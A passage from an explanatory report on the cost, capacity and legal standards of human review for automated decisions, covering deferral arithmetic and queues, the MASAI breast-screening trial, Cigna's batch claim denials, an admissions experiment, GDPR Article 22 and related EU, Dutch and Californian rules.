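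The lender can't calculate these error rates for applicants it refused, because it doesn't know their outcomes. But the conflict ratio still gives a minimum error rate. For each applicant, either the majority or the minority of the models must be wrong, so the share of wrong models is at least the minority's share. If the lender picked one of its models at random, it could therefore expect to be wrong about more than 40% of the 500 most disputed applications.

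The lender should then break these figures down by group, because Haghighat and colleagues cite earlier research in which variation between models disproportionately affected minorities. It should also count disputed applications by week. Five hundred a year averages about ten a week, but a recession could push many more applicants towards the threshold at once, and the lender would need enough reviewers for those weeks.

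## When human review costs too much or takes too long

Once an organisation knows what share of its cases it would defer, it can work out how many reviewers it needs. Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions a month. A review takes 20 minutes on average, and each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviews after holidays, training and meetings. Each reviewer can therefore do 360 reviews a month.

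| Share of cases deferred | Reviews a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 278 |
| 44% | 44,000 | 123 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 84 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 9 |

All three deferral rates are close to figures from published tests. At 3%, the agency saves nearly all of its review work. Marx and his co-authors found that 44% of predictions in the COMPAS data were ambiguous, and at that rate the agency still seems to save more than half.

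### Why the saving can nearly vanish

The table assumes that a deferred case takes as long to review as any other, but models tend to disagree about the cases that also take people longer. Suppose the 44% of cases that are deferred take 40 minutes each. Reviewing them would take 29,333 hours a month, or 245 reviewers, only 33 fewer than would be needed to decide every case by hand. The other 56,000 cases would take people only a little over four minutes each, so handing them to a model saves very little time.

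If the system defers a share d of cases to reviewers, and each deferred case takes k times as long as the average case, staff time falls by a fraction 1 − kd. In this example, k is 2 and d is 0.44, so the agency saves 12% of staff time. It could lose time if reviewers also had to read the model's output and write down why they disagreed with it.

The agency also has to pay for the model. Let F be the model's monthly cost as a fraction of the cost of deciding everything by hand. Deferral is cheaper than full manual review only if

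d < (1 − F) / k.

At $40 an hour, deciding every case by hand costs about $1.33 million a month. If the model costs $200,000 a month to license, monitor and maintain, F is 0.15. The break-even share is then 85% if deferred cases take the average time, but 42.5% if they take twice as long. An agency that defers 44% of its cases at 40 minutes each would spend about $40,000 a month more than it would without the model. It might still want the model for its speed or accuracy on the easy cases.

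An organisation can also compare deferral with letting the model decide every case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) derives the most an organisation should pay per review, which is the cost of the errors that deferral avoids divided by the number of deferred cases. Suppose the model alone would make 15,000 errors a month at $200 each, and 9,400 of them fall among the 30,000 cases it would defer. A review would be worth up to $62.67 if reviewers made no mistakes, but only $32.67 if they were wrong about 15% of these cases. That is $6 more than the $26.67 cost of a 40-minute review.

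### Backlogs and waiting times

Reviewers can keep up only if cases reach them more slowly than they can decide them. If N cases arrive each month and each of R reviewers can decide s of them, the condition is

N × d < R × s.

With 30% of cases deferred, the agency's 84 reviewers receive 30,000 cases a month and can decide 30,240. Suppose applications rise by 10% for one month, so the reviewers receive 33,000 cases. They end the month with a backlog of 2,760, which takes almost a year to clear with a spare capacity of 240 cases a month. With 92 reviewers, the agency would have avoided the backlog, but its staff would have had spare time in every ordinary month.

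Cases wait even in ordinary months, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The standard model of a queue with one reviewer assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary at random in a particular way (they follow an exponential distribution). Let U be the share of her time that the reviewer is busy, and W the average wait before a review starts, measured in review times. Each case spends W + 1 review times in the system, counting its own review, and U new cases arrive per review time. On average, then, U × (W + 1) cases are in the system. A new case has to wait one review time for each of them, including the one in progress, which in this model still has a full review time to run on average. Therefore

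W = U × (W + 1), which gives W = U / (1 − U).

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait in review times | Average wait with 20-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 3 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 33 working hours |

A manager who raises the reviewer's workload by a tenth, from 90% to 99% of her time, makes applicants wait eleven times as long.

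Cases wait less when a larger team shares a queue, because the next case goes to whoever is free first. In the same model, when ten reviewers share a queue and are busy 90% of the time, cases wait about two-thirds of a review time on average. At 99%, the wait rises to nearly ten review times. Random bunching of cases therefore causes less delay at a big agency than at a hospital with one specialist. Sharing a queue helps much less in a recession, when every reviewer gets extra cases at once.

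### Choosing cases for limited reviewers

An agency that can't hire enough reviewers has to choose which cases they review. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove that the cheapest policy is to review cases in order of expected saving, starting with the largest. The expected saving is the expected cost of the model's decision minus that of a review, including the cost of errors in each. Review should stop when the expected saving reaches zero, even if reviewers have time left, because none of the remaining cases would be expected to save anything.

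That proof assumes every review costs the same. When some reviews take longer, the agency should rank cases by the saving per hour of review. Suppose its 100,000 cases fall into four groups, an error costs $200, and reviewers' time costs $40 an hour.

| Cases | Number a month | Model wrong | Reviewer wrong | Minutes per review | Saving per case | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most disputed | 5,000 | 47% | 15% | 55 | $27.33 | $29.82 |
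| Disputed | 10,000 | 35% | 12% | 30 | $26.00 | $52.00 |
| Mildly disputed | 30,000 | 15% | 6% | 20 | $4.67 | $14.00 |
| Undisputed | 55,000 | 6% | 3% | 15 | −$4.00 | −$16.00 |

Reviewing the most disputed cases saves the most per case, but each one takes so long that reviewers would save more by starting with the second group. With 40 reviewers, the agency would save about $250,000 a month by starting with the second group, compared with about $148,000 by starting with the most disputed cases. Another 40 reviewers would add about $147,000, and 40 more after that only $67,000. Reviewing the undisputed cases would lose money.

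*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) gives a similar rule for when each person or model must handle a fixed share of the work. A reviewer who is better than the model at everything should get the cases where her advantage is largest. The method also puts a "shadow price" on each reviewer's capacity, which is roughly the value of adding a little more. In the table, another hour of review is worth $52 beyond the reviewer's wage when the agency has 40 reviewers, but only $14 when it has 80. The agency can use the shadow price to decide whether to hire.

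More review can also raise a system's total cost. Yu and colleagues tested several policies for reviewing predictions of whether the Columbia River would become too warm for salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day cost as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. One policy sent 75% of days to an expert and caught 93% of the model's errors, but it cost the equivalent of 1.24 reviews a day. A fully automatic system with an adjusted threshold cost 0.60. The cheapest policy used only the model's confidence to choose which days to review, and it cost 0.42 while reviewing 31% of days. When the researchers applied the model to ten other river stations, reviewing every day was cheapest at eight, but this result assumed that experts were never wrong and had unlimited time.

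Finding out which reviewer is good at what also takes up reviewers' time. If the agency asked four reviewers to decide the same 5,000 past cases, it would need 20,000 reviews before its router (the model that assigns cases) could assign any. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of reviews by asking at most one expert about each training case and choosing the cases where the answer would improve the router most. In the paper's experiments, this matched the accuracy of the standard method with fewer than 40% of the queries. The method saves reviews only during training, so it doesn't reduce a backlog of live cases.

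### Deferral rules that respond to the backlog

Human reviewers are extremely scarce in content moderation. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer worked 120 hours a month, they would each have to judge more than nine posts a second to cover everything. At 30 seconds a post, they could together review about 0.4% of posts.

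Platforms usually send reviewers only the posts that score between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that the number of posts in this band and the number of reviewers on duty keep changing. On a quiet night, reviewers may run out of work while the model makes mistakes just outside the band. During an election, the band may hold far more posts than reviewers can read. A score that estimates average harm also doesn't show how much posts of the same type differ. A type of post that is harmless on average may include a few dangerous ones, which can make it more useful to review than a type near the threshold whose posts are all alike.

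Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, the platform estimates the harm a wrong decision about a post would do for as long as people are likely to see it. It sends the post for review only if that harm, after weighting, is greater than the harm from adding to the queue, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. Reviewers next take posts from the type with the most waiting, adjusted for how quickly they can review that type. Lykouris and Weng prove that using the model alone, or people alone, can fall short of an ideal use of the same reviewers by an amount that grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay in view, while under their rule the shortfall grows no faster than the square root of that time.

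*To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out how the backlog should affect which of a language model's answers are sent to experts for review. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100, a review costs $10, experts finish one case an hour, and each hour that a case waits costs $1. If nine cases are already waiting, a new one will take ten hours, so sending it for review costs $20 and is worthwhile only if the model's chance of error is above 20%. If 39 are waiting, the chance has to be above 50%. These figures leave out the delay to later cases, which raises the threshold further. In a test on medical exam questions, ignoring the queue did no harm when experts finished each case before the next one arrived, but it did considerable harm when they were slower.

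Both studies assume that reviewers are always right, so they overstate how much each review helps. They also address the fact that only reviewed cases show whether the model was right, so sending fewer cases to reviewers during a busy period leaves less evidence of its mistakes. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve a place in the queue for a post whose review would mainly improve later decisions.

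For decisions about benefits or loans, a standard for review that changes with the backlog has a serious drawback: two applicants with identical files could apply a week apart, and only the one who applied in the quieter week would get a reviewer. People who object to a decision that depends on which model the lender kept would probably object to this too. A public agency might do better to fix the standard in advance and bring in extra staff during busy months.

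### Two radiologists or one

Breast screening in Sweden shows that deferral can work on a large scale. Two radiologists normally read every scan, but radiologists are in short supply. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening supported by an AI system, which scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results on workload.

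The AI system gave 7.2% of scans the top score. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. The reduction could not have been much larger, because every scan still had at least one reader. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

The number of interval cancers is a better test of screening than the number of cancers it detects, since some detected cancers would never have harmed the patient. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76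 in the group with standard double reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the margin the trial's designers had set, and it required far fewer readings.

The trial did not measure how much time the radiologists saved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the first report on the trial, assumed that a radiologist does 50 readings an hour, so the 36,886 readings avoided among the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months. If the scans that still needed two readers also took longer to read, the real saving was smaller, as in the benefits agency.

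The hospital could have cut the work much further. Of the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 7 or less, and radiologists found only six of the group's 244 detected cancers among them. Leaving those scans to the AI system would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings, but it might have missed up to six cancers. Lång and colleagues kept a radiologist on every scan, partly because the legal and ethical questions about letting AI read scans alone are unsettled.

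### Review in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to be denied. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

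Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate. In a fuller account, Cigna says the process is simple code matching, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. It says the check happens after treatment, most patients owe nothing extra after a denial, and doctors do review the claims whose codes don't match. Patients and their doctors can appeal, or the doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. A federal judge let part of a class action over the process go ahead in 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), and the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026.

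Proper review was unattractive because it would have taken much more time and money. At the reported 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months took 100 hours. At 20 minutes each, they would have taken 100,000 hours, or 417 doctors each working 120 hours a month. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, involving a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without review, in effect approving them by default.

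In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If each denial had cost even $200 to review, the reviews would have cost $3.6 million, more than the savings, so adding the test made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on the claims.

Patients then had to find mistakes themselves, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed against the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, but a Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, which had found a deficiency.

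Time pressure can affect ordinary reviews as well. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, says the company warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*). She describes catching errors such as a nurse listing the mother as the patient on a newborn's epilepsy evaluation. A doctor can only find a mistake like that by reading the file.

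### What made the Swedish system workable

The software picked out a similar share of cases in both systems, so that share does not explain the difference between them. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, which leaves about 6% for a doctor, compared with the 7.2% of scans that went to a second radiologist. Proper review can also be quick. At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist spends 72 seconds on each scan and looks at the whole scan.

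One difference is that the Swedish hospital already employed enough radiologists to read every scan twice. Deferral reduced their work, so they had time to spare if the AI system picked out more scans than expected. Cigna's doctors had not been reviewing many of these claims, so any real review would have been new work. The Swedish researchers also knew roughly how much double reading to expect, because their system was calibrated to put about a tenth of scans at each score.

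The radiologists also had the authority and the information to disagree. The researchers told them to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of this group. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The hospital could also discover missed cancers, which usually show up later in the cancer registry, but an insurer that wrongly denies a small claim may never find out if the patient pays the bill.

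### When deferral becomes impractical

The number of reviewers limits the share of cases an organisation can defer. With 40 reviewers, the benefits agency can defer at most 14.4% of its cases, or about 13% if it keeps a tenth of their time free to prevent long waits. The 13% falls to 6.5% if deferred cases take 40 minutes each. Deferral is impractical when the share of cases that need a person stays above this limit and the organisation can't hire more reviewers, whether for lack of money or of qualified people.

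Deferral also doesn't save money when the deferred share is above the break-even point, or when a review costs more than the mistakes it prevents. The second problem is common where there are many decisions and each is worth little, as with small insurance claims. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help, because each additional review loses money. Reviews may still be worthwhile if they also prevent losses to the people the decisions are about, but somebody then has to pay for reviews that don't benefit the organisation.

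Some decisions can't wait for a person, however much the organisation spends on review. A shop needs a card payment approved within seconds, and removing a false post after most people have seen it prevents little harm. In such cases the system has to act first and a person can review the decision afterwards, which helps only if the organisation can still undo it.

An organisation in any of these positions can defer fewer cases, or decide the doubtful ones by a published rule or by default in the person's favour. If it promises everyone a review anyway, it can keep that promise only by spending less time on each case. The agency's 40 reviewers would have less than ten minutes per case if they reviewed all 30,000 deferred cases, and less than three minutes if they reviewed all 100,000 decisions.

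## What reviewers change, and what the law accepts as review

A reviewer who has three minutes for a case can simply adopt the model's answer. If she does, the review doesn't help an applicant who would have received a different result had the organisation kept another, equally good model. Review improves decisions only if reviewers sometimes overrule the model, and do so mainly when it is wrong.

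### An experiment in college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, by Hansol Lee, AJ Alvero, René Kizilcec and Thorsten Joachims, tests whether a model's arbitrariness affects the decisions of people who see its scores. The experiment took place at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions season. Applications had risen, and fewer applicants submitted test scores, which had become optional during the pandemic. To help admissions officers divide their attention, the university showed them a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. A model trained on past decisions estimated each applicant's chance of admission, and the score was the decile of that estimate among all applicants. Officers could use the score to decide what to read first, but it did not admit or reject anyone by itself.

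The researchers built two such models with the same method and the same kinds of facts, training one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers picked one of the two scores at random and showed it to the officers, who did not know which model it came from. Because the models were equally defensible, the researchers could vary the score without knowingly using a worse model for some applicants, which would have been unethical.

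Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a typical error of 0.33 points, so it could easily be chance. The difference also did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. Of twelve comparisons by the size and direction of the gap, three were statistically significant. Showing the higher score helped applicants in one and hurt them in two.

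Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model did not meaningfully affect who got in. Their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But one point is a lot at a university this selective, where it would raise a 4% chance of admission by a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that officers did not mostly follow the score, but the score may still have had a modest influence on individual applicants' chances.

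The experiment can't separate two explanations for the result. Officers may have largely ignored the scores, or they may have used them but disregarded differences of a point or two. Lee and colleagues call the scores meaningful inputs because admission rates rose with them. That is weak evidence, because the models were built to predict officers' decisions from much of the same file, so admission rates would have risen with the scores even if no officer had looked at them.

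The result also does not show that the officers decided correctly. An officer who ignored the score and tossed a coin would also have admitted the same share of applicants whichever score she saw. Admissions have no later outcome that proves a decision right, and the experiment did not measure whether two officers would agree about the same applicant. If officers disagree the way asylum judges do, their review would replace the model's arbitrariness with their own.

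The conditions were also unusually good. The officers were experienced and could read recommendation letters and school reports that the models did not have. They read every application, so the university saved none of the work that deferral is meant to save.

### When overriding a model helps

When a reviewer overrides a model's recommendations, the number of mistakes falls only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. Suppose a model is wrong about 400 of 1,000 disputed applications, and a reviewer overrides 200 of its decisions. If she corrects 150 mistakes and makes 50 new ones, the total falls to 300. If she picks the 200 at random, she will probably correct only about 80 mistakes and make about 120 new ones, so the total rises to about 440.

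Staff who screen calls about child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score and decide whether the county should investigate. They seem to be good at choosing when to override the recommendation. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

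A 2022 study of the same county by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the screeners also reduced racial disparities. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% with the screeners' decisions. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate. To prove that, the county would have to know which children were in danger, including those it never investigated.

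Judges in Kentucky used the same freedom to opposite effect. The state had introduced a recommended default for bail, based on a risk score. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override it with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. Both the screeners and the judges were professionals with the power to disagree, so expertise and authority don't guarantee good overrides.

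The effect of scores on judges also varies. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that in Virginia, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and relied on the scores less over time. Using the scores did not bring the gains in public safety that the tool's designers expected. In a randomised trial, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that showing judges the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

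The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people defer too much to a computer and miss errors that they had the information to catch. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found something close to this in a 2024 study, where people monitoring an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. They concluded that adding a human increased uptake of the automated decisions but reduced their accuracy.

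Copying the model can also make review a waste of money when the reviewer is capable of much better. In the earlier lending example, the model had a 40% chance of being wrong about a disputed application, and a good reviewer had a 15% chance. Suppose she adopts the model's answer without thought in a share f of cases and judges the rest for herself. Her error rate is then

f × 40% + (1 − f) × 15%,

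and her advantage over the model shrinks from 25 percentage points to (1 − f) × 25. A review that costs $13.33 must reduce the chance of a $200 mistake by at least 6.7 points to pay for itself. Once she copies the model in more than about 73% of cases, the lender would do better to drop the review.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers seem to need independent information, time, authority and expertise to review well. The evidence comes mostly from comparing workplaces that also differ in many other ways. Lee and colleagues varied the score but not the officers' working conditions, so they can't tell which condition kept the score from swaying decisions.

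The case for human review is clearest when the reviewer has information the model lacked, because a reviewer who sees only what the model saw has little basis for correcting it. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped advisers decide which students needed attention. Kara Schechtman and her co-authors estimated that advisers plausibly based about two-thirds of their interventions on knowledge the algorithm didn't have.

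A reviewer without that knowledge can check the computer's arithmetic but not much else. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore that employed about 2,500 full-time staff and dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in just over a year. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals automatically. Amazon denied that it fired people this way and said supervisors could override the system. The system counted the minutes in which a worker's scanner was idle. A supervisor who sees only the total can confirm that it is over the limit, but has to talk to the worker to learn whether a broken conveyor belt caused the idle time.

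Reviewers are more likely to copy the computer's answer when they are short of time. In laboratory studies that Lee and colleagues cite, people under time pressure stayed close to the answer the computer displayed. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which SmarterArticles discusses, found that people monitor automation less carefully when they have several tasks at once. This applies to a loan officer who must clear a queue while answering the phone.

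Authority means that the reviewer can change the result without harming her own position. If she has to justify every disagreement but never an agreement, agreeing is safer. But she may still be blamed when the model turns out to be wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because she protects the system's reputation by taking the blame.

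An organisation can repeat the admissions experiment to find out whether its own reviewers copy the model. When two equally good models disagree about an applicant, it can show the reviewer one of the two answers, chosen at random. A reviewer who always copied would approve every applicant shown with a favourable answer and reject the rest. If reviewers approve about half of these applicants, 2,500 cases are enough to measure the effect of the displayed answer with a typical error of two percentage points.

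The override rate is an easier test, but only when the organisation compares it with the model's error rate. If a model is wrong about 3% of routine cases, a reviewer who overrides 2% of its decisions may be doing a good job. But if it is wrong about 40% of deferred cases, a reviewer with the same override rate lets through at least 38 mistakes per 100 files. Deferring only doubtful cases therefore makes careless review easier to detect, because good reviewers should override the model often.

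### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal rule on human review is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

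An organisation may make such a decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

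In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The authorities also said that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review.

That condition protects people because the right to contest a decision under Article 22 applies only if the decision was solely automated. If a bank employee could turn an automated refusal into a human decision by approving it in two seconds, the applicant would lose that right without anyone having properly considered the case. SmarterArticles quotes the researcher Ben Wagner, who calls this arrangement "quasi-automation" and warned in 2019 that rules on purely automated decisions do not cover it. Public complaints may not reveal the problem either, because brief review already seems fair to many people.

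The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The bureau calculates people's credit scores, which banks and landlords use to make decisions. The bureau could argue that it made no automated decision because it only supplied a number, and a bank could argue the same because its staff had the final say. The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to credit bureaus as well as lenders.

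"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, but a test like the admissions experiment could help show whether a decision meets that description. Suppose a bank has two equally good scores for each applicant and shows its staff only one. If staff approve 85% of applicants when they see the higher score and 25% when they see the lower one, the bank would have trouble denying that it draws strongly on the score. The university could deny it much more convincingly, because the displayed score hardly changed its admission rate.

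A person also needs to know why she was refused before she can contest the decision effectively. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation can't refuse just by claiming trade secrecy, and must take that claim to the authority or court hearing the case. Like a published scoring system, an explanation can also reduce the work of review, because the applicant can dispute a single entry.

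In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would affect the contract exception, under which a customer can currently argue that automation was not necessary for her contract because an employee could have handled it.

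The member states seemed less keen on the change. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), found that it had disappeared from an early draft of their position and called the draft's changes "welcome". The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council was heading into talks with the Parliament and the Commission, so the amendments were not yet law. These amendments are separate from the AI Act amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

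### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily shut the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The authority found that the software shut accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and came to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

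The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and had not told drivers enough about them. According to the summary, Uber has since ended both breaches and has appealed.

Uber disputes the facts. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, it says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently removed a driver without human review. In some of the fraud cases, the software had classified a driver's detours as needless and meant to raise the fare. Road works or a passenger's request could explain such a detour, and a human reviewer could have asked the driver about it.

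The decision gives limited guidance on what counts as meaningful review. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, says the deactivations counted as automated because no human was involved at all, so the Dutch authority did not have to decide how much review is enough. A company whose staff approve each suspension in a few seconds can't tell from this case whether it is complying.

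Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes a statement by the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, that such decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". An appeal afterwards would not have met that standard, and it would have come too late for a driver who had already lost a week's income.

Uber argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers across Europe permanently lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But if that figure is right, there were too few permanent removals to justify leaving out human review. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all 126 would have taken 42 hours a year. Even at two hours each, including a call to the driver, it would have taken one employee about six weeks. Temporary suspensions were probably much more common, but the authority has not published their number.

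The authority's guidance from July 2025 already required reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only the ones the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft also required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when they should. These requirements resemble the conditions that the research points to. Meeting them takes time, because reviewers must first find the relevant information that the model didn't use.

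### Corroboration in California, and rules elsewhere

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, regulates human review of automated decisions at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. As SmarterArticles describes the law, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

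This specifies what the reviewer must do more precisely than Article 22 does. A warehouse supervisor could not satisfy it by rereading the record of idle minutes. It also settles unresolved doubt in the worker's favour, much as a favourable default does. Its weakness is that a reviewer looking for support will often find some. Most personnel files contain a late arrival or a lukewarm appraisal, and neither shows that the computer's reason for a dismissal was sound.

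The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and workers can't sue. Suppose a proper review takes two hours at $40 an hour, or $80. If the state catches fewer than 16% of violations, skipping the review costs less on average, leaving aside damage to the employer's reputation and other legal risks. The Act also left out the advance notice that a bill vetoed in 2025 would have required, so workers will learn of the automated system only after it has affected them.

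Colorado is still writing its rules on notice, correction and reconsideration under its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and its Department of Law issued an interim draft on 6 October 2026. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill describes a formal comment on that draft. The comment asks for reasons specific to each decision. A job applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check. If she learns that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can question the record or how the employer applied the rule. Thornhill also wants reviewers to have authority to change the outcome, people to be protected from avoidable harm while a review is pending, and records to be kept of what the reviewer considered, so that regulators can tell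 whether the reviewer examined the case or just signed off on it. The state has not said it will adopt these proposals.

The United Kingdom has given organisations more freedom to let a model decide first. Since February 2026, Rijo explains, its law has allowed significant automated decisions that do not involve sensitive data, as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

### Whether an organisation may defer only uncertain cases

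Deferring doubtful cases to people isn't enough to satisfy the GDPR, because the model still decides the rest alone. If one of those decisions is a refusal with serious consequences, Article 22 applies however confident the model was. A loan refusal is still made without a person even if all 100 models in an ensemble vote for it. The lender needs one of the three exceptions, and if it relies on contract or consent, a person must review the refusal at the applicant's request.

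The Dutch authority is less strict about systems that only select cases for people to examine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that government bodies may use such systems without specific legislation if a meaningful human assessment follows. They must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, then reassess it periodically. In August 2025 the authority nevertheless urged the Dutch tax administration to plan a check of its selection tools against Article 22 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)).

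Selection of this kind is easier to justify because tax returns that the software doesn't select are accepted, so the people without a human reviewer have little to complain about. A lender's system may also select doubtful applications for review, but it refuses the clearly weak ones automatically. Those applicants have the most reason to complain, and they get no reviewer unless they ask for one.

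The rules lead to very different amounts of work. Suppose the benefits agency that makes 100,000 decisions a month, and whose reviewers can each do 360 reviews, refuses 30,000 applicants. Suppose also that its models seriously disagree about 10,000 cases, half of which end in refusal.

| What people review | Reviews a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases only | 10,000 | 28 |
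| Refusals, if 5% of those refused ask | 1,500 | 5 |
| Refusals, if 20% of those refused ask | 6,000 | 17 |
| Uncertain cases, and automatic refusals if 5% ask | 11,250 | 32 |
| Every refusal before it takes effect | 30,000 | 84 |

An agency that uses deferral needs only four more reviewers to add a right to review on request, as long as few people use it. Those reviewers may find mistakes that deferral would miss because all the agency's models made them. However, requests could multiply within a month if a charity helped people to file them or a newspaper ran a story about wrongful refusals.

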